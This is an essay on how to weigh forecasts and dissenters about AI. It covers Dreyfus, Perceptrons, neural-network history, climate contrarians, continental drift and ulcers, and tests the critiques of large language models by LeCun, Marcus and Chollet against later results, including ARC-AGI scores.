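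None of these groups has earned much trust on *AI's effects in the wider world*. Musk's failed predictions about driving and Hinton's about radiology were of this kind. The heads of AI companies know their products, but it makes sense to allow up to three times as long as they say. Enthusiasts' revenue forecasts have been too low, so following the usual advice to discount the hype would have made them less accurate. For jobs, public opinion or the automation of research, it is better to ask people who study those subjects and to look for data from actual use.

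Past accuracy on short-term questions has so far been little help in judging forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Someone who predicted every MATH score correctly would deserve attention for her next test forecast, but she would still need a separate argument that high test scores lead to general intelligence.

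These results are strong evidence against sceptics who predicted that language models would stop improving at mathematics or programming, but much weaker evidence against a critic who expected the scores to rise and thinks they measure the wrong thing. Her claim is about real work. Naam's data support it, but the companies' revenue does not.

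## Dissenters who were right and dissenters who were wrong

Forecasting contests about AI go back only about ten years, so people who argue over its direction often turn to older history. Critics of language models cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted the AI of the 1960s. Defenders cite the researchers who kept working on neural networks after most of the field had given them up. Dreyfus and these researchers were largely right, but their examples help an outsider today only if an outsider at the time could have recognised that they were right. She also needs to know how many other dissenters were wrong.

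### Hubert Dreyfus and the rule-based programs

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired Dreyfus through his brother, who worked there, to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that every part of the field had an impressive early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. Newell and Simon's chess program, which was supposed to lead to a world champion by 1967, had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

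He thought these programs fell short because they could use only facts and rules that somebody had spelled out. A person betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. People can notice such a fact when it matters without going through a list. A program that checks every possibly relevant fact will never finish, and one that checks a fixed list will sometimes miss the fact that matters. Language poses a similar problem. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, and their meanings depend on it in turn, so a program that has to settle each meaning exactly before it can settle the next will never settle any of them.

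Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas and gave a verdict on each, which makes his forecast unusually easy to check.

| Area | Some of his examples | Verdict in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Word-by-word translation | Computers can do it | They already could |
| Everyday understanding | Real translation, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Beyond digital computers | Hand-written rules did poorly, but neural networks now do much of it |
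| Simple formal problems | Checkers, proofs in basic logic | Computers can do it | They did |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go | Computers can do only a little | Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading Go player in 2016 |

Muehlhauser judges that the critique was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He was surprised, having expected little from a philosopher whose dissertation was on Heidegger. The second row gives the main reason to agree with him. Researchers spent decades writing rules for language and vision, but the approach that finally worked learns from examples.

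Dreyfus overreached when he extended his conclusion from these programs to the machines that ran them. He wrote that real progress in the two difficult areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Muehlhauser treats such remarks as loose wording, because other passages suggest that Dreyfus meant digital computers running hand-written rules. This reading is only partly convincing, because although Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, he dismissed the idea as hopeless in practice and recommended non-digital machines for the long run. He also quoted Claude Shannon's hope for a computer in which no single component has a simple, easily described function. Neural networks fit that description well, and they run on ordinary digital computers.

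Dreyfus was more clearly wrong about chess, even on the narrower reading of his claim. Deep Blue won with very fast search and largely handwritten rules for evaluating positions.

### How the field answered Dreyfus

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replied at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He accused Dreyfus of almost always getting his facts wrong and of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could succeed. He also reported with some pleasure that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while the paper was in press.

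Papert's best objection concerned the size of the machines. Even if these tasks were beyond existing computers, he asked, would they also be beyond one that was thousands or millions of times larger? Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of their first decade. One of the chess programs he discussed ran on an IBM 704, and Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a Samsung smartphone released in 2015 is 2.9 million times as fast.

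An observer in 1968 would have found evidence for both men. The chess programs were improving, as Papert said. But in 1966 a government advisory committee had reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was expected soon, which supported Dreyfus.

She could also have compared the replies with Dreyfus's original report. Muehlhauser found that AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus and, when they did, often misrepresented him in ways that are easy to detect. This check is useful for a novice because it takes much less expertise than judging the arguments. But it would not have been conclusive. Muehlhauser admits he might have found Dreyfus persuasive and then decided there must be a technical flaw he couldn't see, because the experts were unimpressed. A sensible observer could have doubted that hand-written rules would ever handle ordinary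 language, but she had no good reason to think digital computers never would.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Papert had complained about generalising from one algorithm, but his own readers soon did the same. In 1969 he and Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of Rosenblatt's type of neural network. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It learns by adjusting the weights.

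A perceptron of this kind cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold θ. The perceptron would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work, however long the perceptron trains.

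XOR is the smallest case of the problem of deciding whether the number of black points in a picture is odd. Rosenblatt's machines had fixed detectors, each covering some of the points, that fed into an adjustable unit. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can solve the problem only if at least one detector covers all the points. They found related limits on its ability to tell whether a figure is in one piece.

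A network with one more layer can compute XOR easily. One intermediate unit switches on if at least one input is 1, and another switches on only if both are. The output unit switches on when the first is on and the second is off, which gives the right answer in all four cases. Anyone could have checked this by hand in 1969, but researchers lacked a good way for such a network to learn its own weights. Minsky and Papert guessed that extending perceptrons to more layers would prove "sterile", but they had no theorem to support this judgement.

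Many readers nevertheless thought the book had ruled out neural networks in general, and Papert (1988) complained in *One AI or Many?* that they had read it as proving far more than it did. He retold the usual history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. The artificial sister wants all the Defense Department's research money, so two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, set out to kill her natural sister.

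In 1989 the sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed people in the United States about the dispute over neural networks. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. Once such a dispute is over, he argues, the losers find it harder and harder to make their case, because everyone else builds on the winners' view and forgets that it was ever in doubt. His 1996 article attributes the "official" reading of the proofs to the rise of symbolic AI, which had gained its own funding and authority. Researchers rewrote that history when neural networks revived.

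If Olazaran is right, much of the agreement against neural networks in the 1970s was second-hand. Like the followers of Goldman's guru, a student who learned from her professor that Minsky and Papert had settled the matter added little evidence to the professor's opinion. But Olazaran goes too far when he also claims that one side's technical superiority results from winning the controversy and so can't explain why it won. The XOR proof is valid whichever side is more popular, and the field finally accepted neural networks largely because they made fewer mistakes on a public test.

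### The minority who carried on

A few researchers kept working on neural networks, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* that backpropagation could train a network's intermediate layers. By 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained a network to read handwritten postcodes. But computers and datasets were too small for neural networks to show a clear advantage on harder problems, and most of the field preferred other methods.

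The decisive result came in 2012, at an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep neural network with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team. Within a few years, most researchers in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

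In 1975, a careful reader of *Perceptrons* could have known that its proofs did not rule out networks with more layers, but not that anyone would learn to train them well. By 1995, networks could read handwriting, but other methods worked about as well and were easier to use. In AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention the view that the low interest in neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s was a prudent response to the evidence of the time. It was plausibly prudent for most researchers to work on other things, but it was much less reasonable to believe there was a mathematical proof that neural networks would never succeed.

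### The early believers in powerful AI

After 2012 few researchers doubted that neural networks were useful, but only a minority thought they might soon lead to something far more powerful. In his 2026 essay *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews describes how he misjudged the people who took this possibility seriously. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists as a journalist and was surprised by how much they talked about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared a speculative worry about a technology that did not exist would distract the movement from helping the world's poorest people. He now thinks it is extremely obvious that he was wrong. The people he remembers meeting there include Chris Olah, who later helped found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who is now responsible for the personality of its model Claude.

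Matthews had thought that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. But their silence was strong evidence against the believers only if they would have spoken up had the believers been right. Suppose the chance of such silence was 95% if AI would remain unimportant for decades, and 80% if AI would soon transform the world. The silence then favoured dismissing the idea by only about 1.2 to 1, so someone who had given the believers a 20% chance of being right should have lowered it to about 17%.

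He also admits to a bias against anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but the case for much more powerful AI rested on extrapolation and abstract argument, which he distrusted. He still thinks such reasoning is risky, and cites the Extropians, a group of technological optimists whose predictions often went badly wrong. The example is awkward for his conclusion because Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Muehlhauser, participated heavily in the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. An observer in 2015 who checked the record of that wider circle would therefore have found many failures.

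Matthews now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI a decade ago "much, much more". This calls for some caution, because the people he names from the conference are those whose careers turned out to be remarkable, and he now works for a grant-maker that has long funded work on risks from AI. He also says they disagreed among themselves and were united by openness to the possibility that AI could matter enormously. He was wrong to reject that possibility, but being open to it is a much weaker position than forecasting that scaling will lead to AGI. He says he is still extremely sceptical when someone predicts economic growth of 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses the idea outright, which is a sensible change.

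Even people who took AI seriously early on disagree about which of them were right. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that Open Philanthropy (for which Muehlhauser wrote his history and where Matthews now works) let mistaken estimates control its funding. His main example on timing was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which gave a median date of about 2050 for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. He asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought catastrophe more likely, had any real power over that funding before ChatGPT was released.

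People familiar with the organisation's grants replied that many staff had held such views and had directed much of the AI safety funding towards scenarios in which AI came early. Others pointed out that 2050 was only the middle of a wide range, and that Cotra had given about a 15% chance by 2036. Her median was also about ten years earlier than the date researchers gave for HLMI in the 2022 survey, although the definitions differ.

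Yudkowsky's statements show how hard it is to sort people into those who foresaw how AI would develop and those who didn't. He was in the minority who expected AI to become extremely dangerous, but in December 2022 he shared the majority's doubt about scaling, guessing that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough to produce AGI. AI has not yet had an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, so nobody can say whether the date Cotra predicted for it was too late.

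### Taube's appeal to Gödel's theorem

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published one of the first books against AI in 1961. His first major argument used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply, and Taube concluded from the theorem that machine intelligence was impossible.

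Muehlhauser objects that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so a machine might be too, and Taube never seems to answer this. Defenders of such arguments usually reply that people can see the truth of a statement that the machine can't prove. But the statement is certain to be true only if the system is consistent, and people often can't tell whether a complicated system is consistent. Most intelligent activity also doesn't require infallible proof. Human translators make occasional mistakes, and the theorem doesn't stop a machine from translating as well as they do. Readers could have found these faults in 1961 without knowing how computers would develop.

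Taube also argued that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have it. For the next few years he looked right, since machine translation failed badly enough to lose its government funding. But he based the claim about intuition mainly on Gödel's theorem again. In another chapter he seemed to argue that machines couldn't learn, although he admitted that some programs already learned to play games such as checkers.

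Taube and Dreyfus had both doubted machine translation, but Dreyfus had much better arguments. He had explained why some programs worked and others didn't, while Taube's argument would have ruled out programs that already existed. Someone who looked only at the results in 1966 might have rated the two about equally. A correct prediction is therefore much better evidence of judgement when the reasons behind it also hold up.

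### Counting the dissenters who failed

People still discuss Taube, but they forget most mavericks who were wrong, as Lewis warned. This can make dissenters seem right far more often than they are. Suppose a thousand people reject the consensus in their fields and 20 of them are right. If historians remember half of those 20 but only 1% of the other 980, the history books will contain ten successful dissenters and about ten unsuccessful ones. A reader would think half of all dissenters are right, when the true figure is 2%.

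Estimating the real figure requires a set of dissenters chosen without regard to whether they succeeded. In one of the best attempts, published in 2015, the climate scientist Rasmus Benestad and several colleagues re-analyzed 38 papers that disagreed with the consensus on climate change. They chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention, according to Sustainable Brands' *Contrarian Climate Studies Contain Notable Scientific Errors*. Benestad wrote a program to repeat each analysis and find out what led to its conclusions.

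Katharine Hayhoe, one of his co-authors, said that every analysis contained an error and that correcting it brought the results into line with the consensus (World Economic Forum, 2017). Many of the papers reported only the results that suited their conclusion. Others used unsuitable statistics or ignored basic physics. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by Desdemona Despair, some results were also artefacts of one particular experimental set-up.

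If these papers had been a random sample of independent attempts to overturn the consensus, finding no successes among 38 would suggest a low success rate. At a true rate of 7.6%, the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.924³⁸ ≈ 0.05). A few dissenters in every hundred could still have been right.

But the sample was not random, and Benestad was not a neutral judge. He explains on RealClimate (2015) that the project grew out of a dispute over a 2011 paper, after someone urged him to publish a formal rebuttal. An early version, Benestad et al. (2013), in *Agnotology*, came with free software so that others could check the work, which reduces the concern about bias but does not remove it.

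The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness. ScienceAlert reports that another co-author, Dana Nuccitelli, had no doubt that the same scrutiny would find errors in papers that supported the consensus. If it found errors in all papers with wrong conclusions and in 60% of papers with correct ones, an error would be only about 1.7 times as likely in a paper with a wrong conclusion. Hayhoe's other claim is much better evidence, because correcting a minor error rarely reverses a paper's conclusion. To confirm it, somebody would have to re-analyse papers from both sides without knowing which side each was on.

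Climate dissenters' low success rate doesn't necessarily apply to critics of language models. Climate scientists have several independent kinds of evidence and a well-tested physical theory, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what it takes to build AGI. By the AAAI survey, a critic who only doubts that scaling will be enough isn't a dissenter. The climate result is a better warning for someone who is nearly certain that scaling will be enough, or that it won't, since almost no body of experts supports that much confidence.

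### Continental drift and stomach ulcers

Dissenters in other sciences have been right about something important, but the time it took to show this varied widely. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move, citing matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. He also believed that Greenland was drifting by metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres.

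In the 1960s, more than fifty years after Wegener's proposal, geologists accepted that continents move. By then, surveys had found matching magnetic stripes in the sea floor on either side of underwater ridges. New rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field occasionally reverses, so the stripes showed that the sea floor was spreading outwards from the ridges. Wegener had been right that continents move but wrong about the cause, much as Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules but wrong about digital computers.

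In the early 1980s, two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, proposed that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, which doctors usually blamed on acid and stress. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but this was a single case and he did not get an ulcer. Controlled trials were more convincing because they showed that ulcers returned much less often after antibiotics had killed the bacteria. In 1994, only about twelve years after the two doctors proposed the idea, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended treating infected ulcer patients with antibiotics.

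The ulcer dispute was shorter largely because doctors could treat patients and see within a year or so whether the ulcers came back. Geologists needed maps of the ocean floor that did not exist in Wegener's lifetime, and neural-network researchers needed data and computers that arrived only 26 years after the 1986 paper. When nobody has been able to run the decisive test, a long period of rejection is only weak evidence against a minority view. It is not evidence for the view either, since wrong ideas also go unaccepted for decades.

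### Does an old victory count against new sceptics?

Neural-network researchers have proved sceptics wrong before, and many expect to do so again. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing around 2022, thought this history had made the researchers overconfident. In their view, after decades of being told that neural networks couldn't do various things, researchers tended to dismiss anyone who doubted that AI could predict crime or job performance as another uninformed outsider.

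The argument is that the obstacles have changed since the 1980s, when neural networks lacked data and computing power, both of which engineers eventually supplied. In medicine or lending, the harder problem may be deciding what the system should predict, or handling rare cases in which a mistake is disastrous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a team of data scientists in car financing who struggled even to define the quantity they wanted to predict, a problem that a bigger network does not solve.

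The failure of one objection is usually some evidence against a different one, though they are right that it need not be. Suppose that 90% of past objections to neural networks have failed. Someone hears a new objection and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is of the same type. If it isn't, she has no idea whether it will fail, so she gives it a 50% chance of failing. Her overall estimate that it will fail should be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%, or 70%. The record would be irrelevant only if she were certain that the new objection was of a different type. But the 90% may be too high, because researchers enjoy telling stories about objections that failed and have little reason to remember those that held up.

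Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up well where they applied it to professions and physical products. Radiologists still have jobs, and driverless taxis spread much more slowly than Musk had promised. Their argument has held up less well on how widely a claim by the AI researcher Rich Sutton applies. Sutton had argued that attempts to build human expertise into AI systems hold back progress. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that his examples came from highly restricted domains, such as chess and Go, or from narrow tasks in vision and language. Since then, language models have improved at mathematics and programming faster than most forecasters expected.

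A commenter on their essay had already objected that language as a whole is nothing like chess or Go. The commenter opposed AI hype, but the objection supports Sutton's argument. If language is a broad and ill-defined domain, success there is better evidence that the method is general than success at a board game.

Narayanan and Kapoor also declined to argue against the claim that AGI was near, saying only that discussion of it had lost touch with reality. Their argument about medicine and lending therefore doesn't rule out language models leading to AGI, particularly if AGI means intellectual ability rather than successful use in hospitals.

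The same standard applies to critics who cite Dreyfus. His success against hand-written rules is good evidence against language models only if they share the weakness he identified. Language models do not work from a hand-written list of facts and rules, and they cope with ambiguous sentences that would have defeated the programs of 1965. A critic can still argue that they miss the equivalent of the jockey's quarrel when a situation is unlike anything in their training data, but she would have to test today's models to show it, because Dreyfus's evidence came from programs that worked very differently.

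## Testing the claim that large language models are a dead end

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and François Chollet each have a technical argument against relying on large language models. LeCun thinks that the models' errors build up and that text teaches them too little about the physical world. Marcus thinks the models cannot reason reliably without symbols. Chollet thinks they adapt badly to tasks unlike those in their training data. All three researchers know the field well and have made claims specific enough to test against later models.

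An outsider can put the same five questions to each of them:

- Is the critic claiming that the method can never reach AGI, that it needs a new idea, that another method would be faster, or that AGI is far off?
- Does the argument name a mechanism that would also explain what language models do well?
- What did the critic rule out in advance, and did it happen?
- Has the critic openly revised the claim?
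- Would informed opponents accept the critic's description of their view?

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Carlini (2025) explains why critics should name a failure in advance. Physics shows that no tower can reach the Moon, but no known law sets a comparable limit on language models. Critics instead name something the models will never do, and when a model does it, they name something else. Carlini made this mistake himself in about 2021, when it seemed obvious to him that a system trained to predict text could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He had an interest in the matter because he was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay. He still expected some fundamental obstacle, but admitted that he had no idea what it would be.

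### LeCun on errors that compound

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token becomes part of the text from which the model chooses the next. In 2023 LeCun argued in his talks that this dooms the method. Suppose every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, with no way back. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

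P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 90% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time. At 10,000 tokens, the chance of a correct answer is below 0.01%. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

The weak point is the assumption that a model cannot recover from an error. A mathematician who makes a mistake halfway through a proof often notices it a page later. Suppose that at each token a model has a probability *e* of going wrong and, once it has gone wrong, a probability *r* of recovering. In a long answer, the chance of being on track then settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*), which is 91% if *e* is 0.001 and *r* is 0.01. Whether errors compound therefore depends on how well models find and correct their own mistakes, which researchers can measure.

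In its simple form, the formula also implies that longer answers should be worse. But reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of intermediate work before they answer, are much better at mathematics than models that answer at once. One reason, according to Carlini, is that a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of steps for each token, but it can perform more if it writes down its working and reads it back. Extra tokens add computation as well as opportunities for error, and in mathematics the computation has mattered more.

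LeCun has better support on long practical tasks. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that a task would take a person. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. If this pattern holds, it seriously limits the use of these systems for work that must be dependable. A system that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would reach a 90% success rate only on tasks of up to about an hour and a half, and 99% only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

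But the formula doesn't set a fixed limit on how long a task a system can complete. The length at which a system succeeds half the time is about 0.69/*e*, so halving the error rate *e* doubles that length, and newer models have repeatedly cut the error rate. Compounding errors can explain why reliability lags behind ability, but they don't imply that progress will stop.

In September 2026, LeCun told students in Paris that language models are not a viable path to systems with human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His conclusion hasn't changed, but he now describes the models' weaknesses more narrowly. In 2024 he told the *Financial Times* that they "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term". In October 2026, according to the Chinese news site IT之家, he said in Seoul that they do very well at programming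 and mathematics, because these involve predictable sequences, but badly at understanding the physical world, because it is much harder to predict.

The newer version is a better theory because it covers successes as well as failures. But LeCun offered it after many of the successes, and "predictable" seems a poor description of research mathematics. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. thezvi writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, though mathematicians still have to make sure that the formal statement means what it should. If the proof is correct, nobody could have predicted its steps from earlier texts in any ordinary sense.

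Informed opponents would also object to how LeCun describes the training of language models. According to Alliancy's account of his talk, he said the models essentially learn to predict the next word in a sequence. Training does begin that way, but laboratories then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. This teaches the model to choose words that lead to correct answers, not only words that people would probably have written.

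### Marcus on symbols and reliability

Marcus's argument goes back to experiments he published in 1998. He trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. A person would soon guess that the output always matches the input. When Marcus gave the network an odd number such as 1111, it answered 1110, because the part that produced the last digit had only learned to output 0. He concluded that such networks pick up patterns within the range of their training examples but do not learn rules that hold for every value. He thinks a system needs variables and explicit operations on them, as in algebra, to learn such rules.

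This mechanism explains both success and failure, since a network should do well near its training data and badly far from it. It is harder to use for forecasting, because when a model is trained on much of the internet, almost any question resembles something in its training data, and Marcus has no way to measure in advance which questions are too far from it.

Later models overcame several of the failures he cited. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which someone added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drank it. GPT-3 continued the story by writing that the person was dead. Later models do not make that mistake. In March 2022 he published an article titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", but several years of rapid improvement soon followed.

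He has also made forecasts precise enough to test. In June 2022, two and a half years before his bet with Miles Brundage, he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 on what AI would be unable to do by 2029. His five tasks included working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen and translating arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The mathematical prediction looks likely to fail after the Lean proofs of 2026, although one spectacular proof doesn't show that AI can handle any proof someone might choose. The prediction about the kitchen still looks likely to hold.

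Marcus claims in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that models have lasting weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalisation. His evidence includes a 2025 study in which Apple researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. The models solved small versions of the puzzles but failed completely on large ones.

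A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767. Someone who knew the rule perfectly but slipped on average once in 10,000 moves would finish the ten-disk puzzle 90% of the time and the fifteen-disk puzzle only 4% of the time. Failure on very large towers therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule. Apple had stronger evidence, because giving the models the procedure hardly helped them. However, some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the models lost marks for not solving them. Marcus dismisses the replies to the study as weak and points out that the most popular one began as a joke, but the objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct.

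Marcus wants to add to the main method and keep neural networks as one component, whereas Steven Byrnes expects a different algorithm to reach AGI. Marcus already held this position in 2018, when he wrote that nobody needed to abandon deep learning but that it should be one tool among many. Critics who say he retreated to it recently are therefore mistaken, although his headlines have often sounded more sweeping.

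### An essay that began with a probability of zero

Someone can accept Marcus's diagnosis and still draw far too strong a conclusion from it. In 2022 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum entered an essay for a prize from the Future Fund, a charitable fund that had estimated a 20% chance of AGI by January 2043. The contributor wrote that the chance was close to zero, and the essay's original title gave it as zero.

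One piece of evidence was a mistake by GPT-3. The contributor asked it, in effect, whether "the moon is made of green cheese and cows chew cud" implies "the moon is made of green cheese". It does, because "A and B" always implies "A". GPT-3 answered no, apparently based only on the fact that the moon isn't made of cheese. This was a fair criticism of GPT-3, but a forecast for 2043 also needed a reason why later models would keep making the mistake. A system that writes proofs in Lean has to apply this rule and many others like it constantly.

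The main argument used Python, a programming language with an exact grammar. A model can write correct Python after seeing many examples, without being given that grammar. The contributor inferred that models only imitate the products of a rule-based system, and that the same may be true of English. As a case in which imitation should fail, he cited a new operator that Python's developers proposed in 2018. A human programmer can use it after reading its definition, but a model trained on older programs would never produce it.

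Even if this is right about how people's minds work, it has little bearing on AGI, which depends on what a system can do. A system that did the full range of intellectual work by imitation would qualify. The new operator example is more useful because it involves a task that models should be unable to do if the argument holds. But an engineer can now put the operator's definition into a model's input, as a human programmer would look it up, and today's coding systems routinely read documentation before writing a program.

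The essay also ruled out hybrid systems almost in passing, although it said that deep learning combined with symbolic reasoning could be very powerful. And its conclusion undermined its own estimate. The contributor recalled the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, who joked in 1960 that thinking machines might be 10 or 500 years away, and wrote that we are no better placed to say which. Someone who really has no idea where between 10 and 500 years the date lies, and spreads her probability evenly over the orders of magnitude, gives AGI within twenty years a chance of

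ln(20/10) / ln(500/10) = 0.69/3.91, or about 18%.

That is nearly the Future Fund's estimate. If she spreads it evenly over the years instead, she gets 2%, which is still not zero.

Readers heavily downvoted the essay, mostly without comment, and several said the zero was the reason. No evidence can move a credence of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The contributor apologised for the title and promised to change it, but he kept the argument and repeatedly asked for someone to find its flaw. Another participant complained that an equally overconfident title in favour of AGI would have had a kinder reception, which may well be true.

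### Chollet and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet has done more than the other two to turn his argument into a test. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* distinguishes intelligence from skill, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how unfamiliar the tasks are. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed ten games to learn and the other ten million, Chollet would call the first much more intelligent, other things being equal.

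According to Chollet, a language model stores a vast number of patterns and small procedures and applies whichever fits. It does well when a task resembles something in its training data and badly when it has to build a new procedure on the spot. Like Marcus's mechanism, this can explain both successes and failures, but Chollet also built puzzles to separate them. In the original ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no specialised knowledge, and each has its own rule, so memory should not help much.

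When Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in June 2024, they said that progress towards AGI had stalled and that new ideas were needed. Models have since made rapid progress on three versions of the prize's test.

| Version | What the solver has to do | Early result for language models | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few examples | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
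| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combine several rules, or apply them according to context | Below 5% (March 2025) | About 54% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Explore an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, standard software) |

The first big jump came in December 2024, six months after the prize launched, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could.

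Chollet guessed that o3 did better because it searched through many possible chains of reasoning and judged them as it went, which would make it more than a language model. An OpenAI researcher replied that o3 was a language model trained with more reinforcement learning. If the researcher is right, a language model did what Chollet had thought such models could not do, though not by training on more text alone.

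People still quote his older remarks as if they were about today's systems. In a podcast recorded in 2024, before o3, he said that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet repeated this remark in 2026 and added that no language model had come close to the mark on ARC-AGI, which the results in the table contradict. The remark combines two claims, that language models need a new idea and that another method would have been faster, and the scores bear mostly on the first.

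GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, and people on each side tend to quote only one. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports scores of 62.7% with the ARC Prize's standard software, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. Without the adapter, the model loses part of its earlier reasoning as a game goes on. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with rival models. The higher score is more relevant to what OpenAI's whole system can do, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports many researchers' objection that rival developers have no access to the adapter.

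Either score is far above what Chollet's account would have suggested for a language model in 2024. Live Science also reports that Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers on average. Chollet wanted to measure efficiency in unfamiliar environments, but the action count excludes Astra's enormous amount of prior training, which his 2019 definition would count against it.

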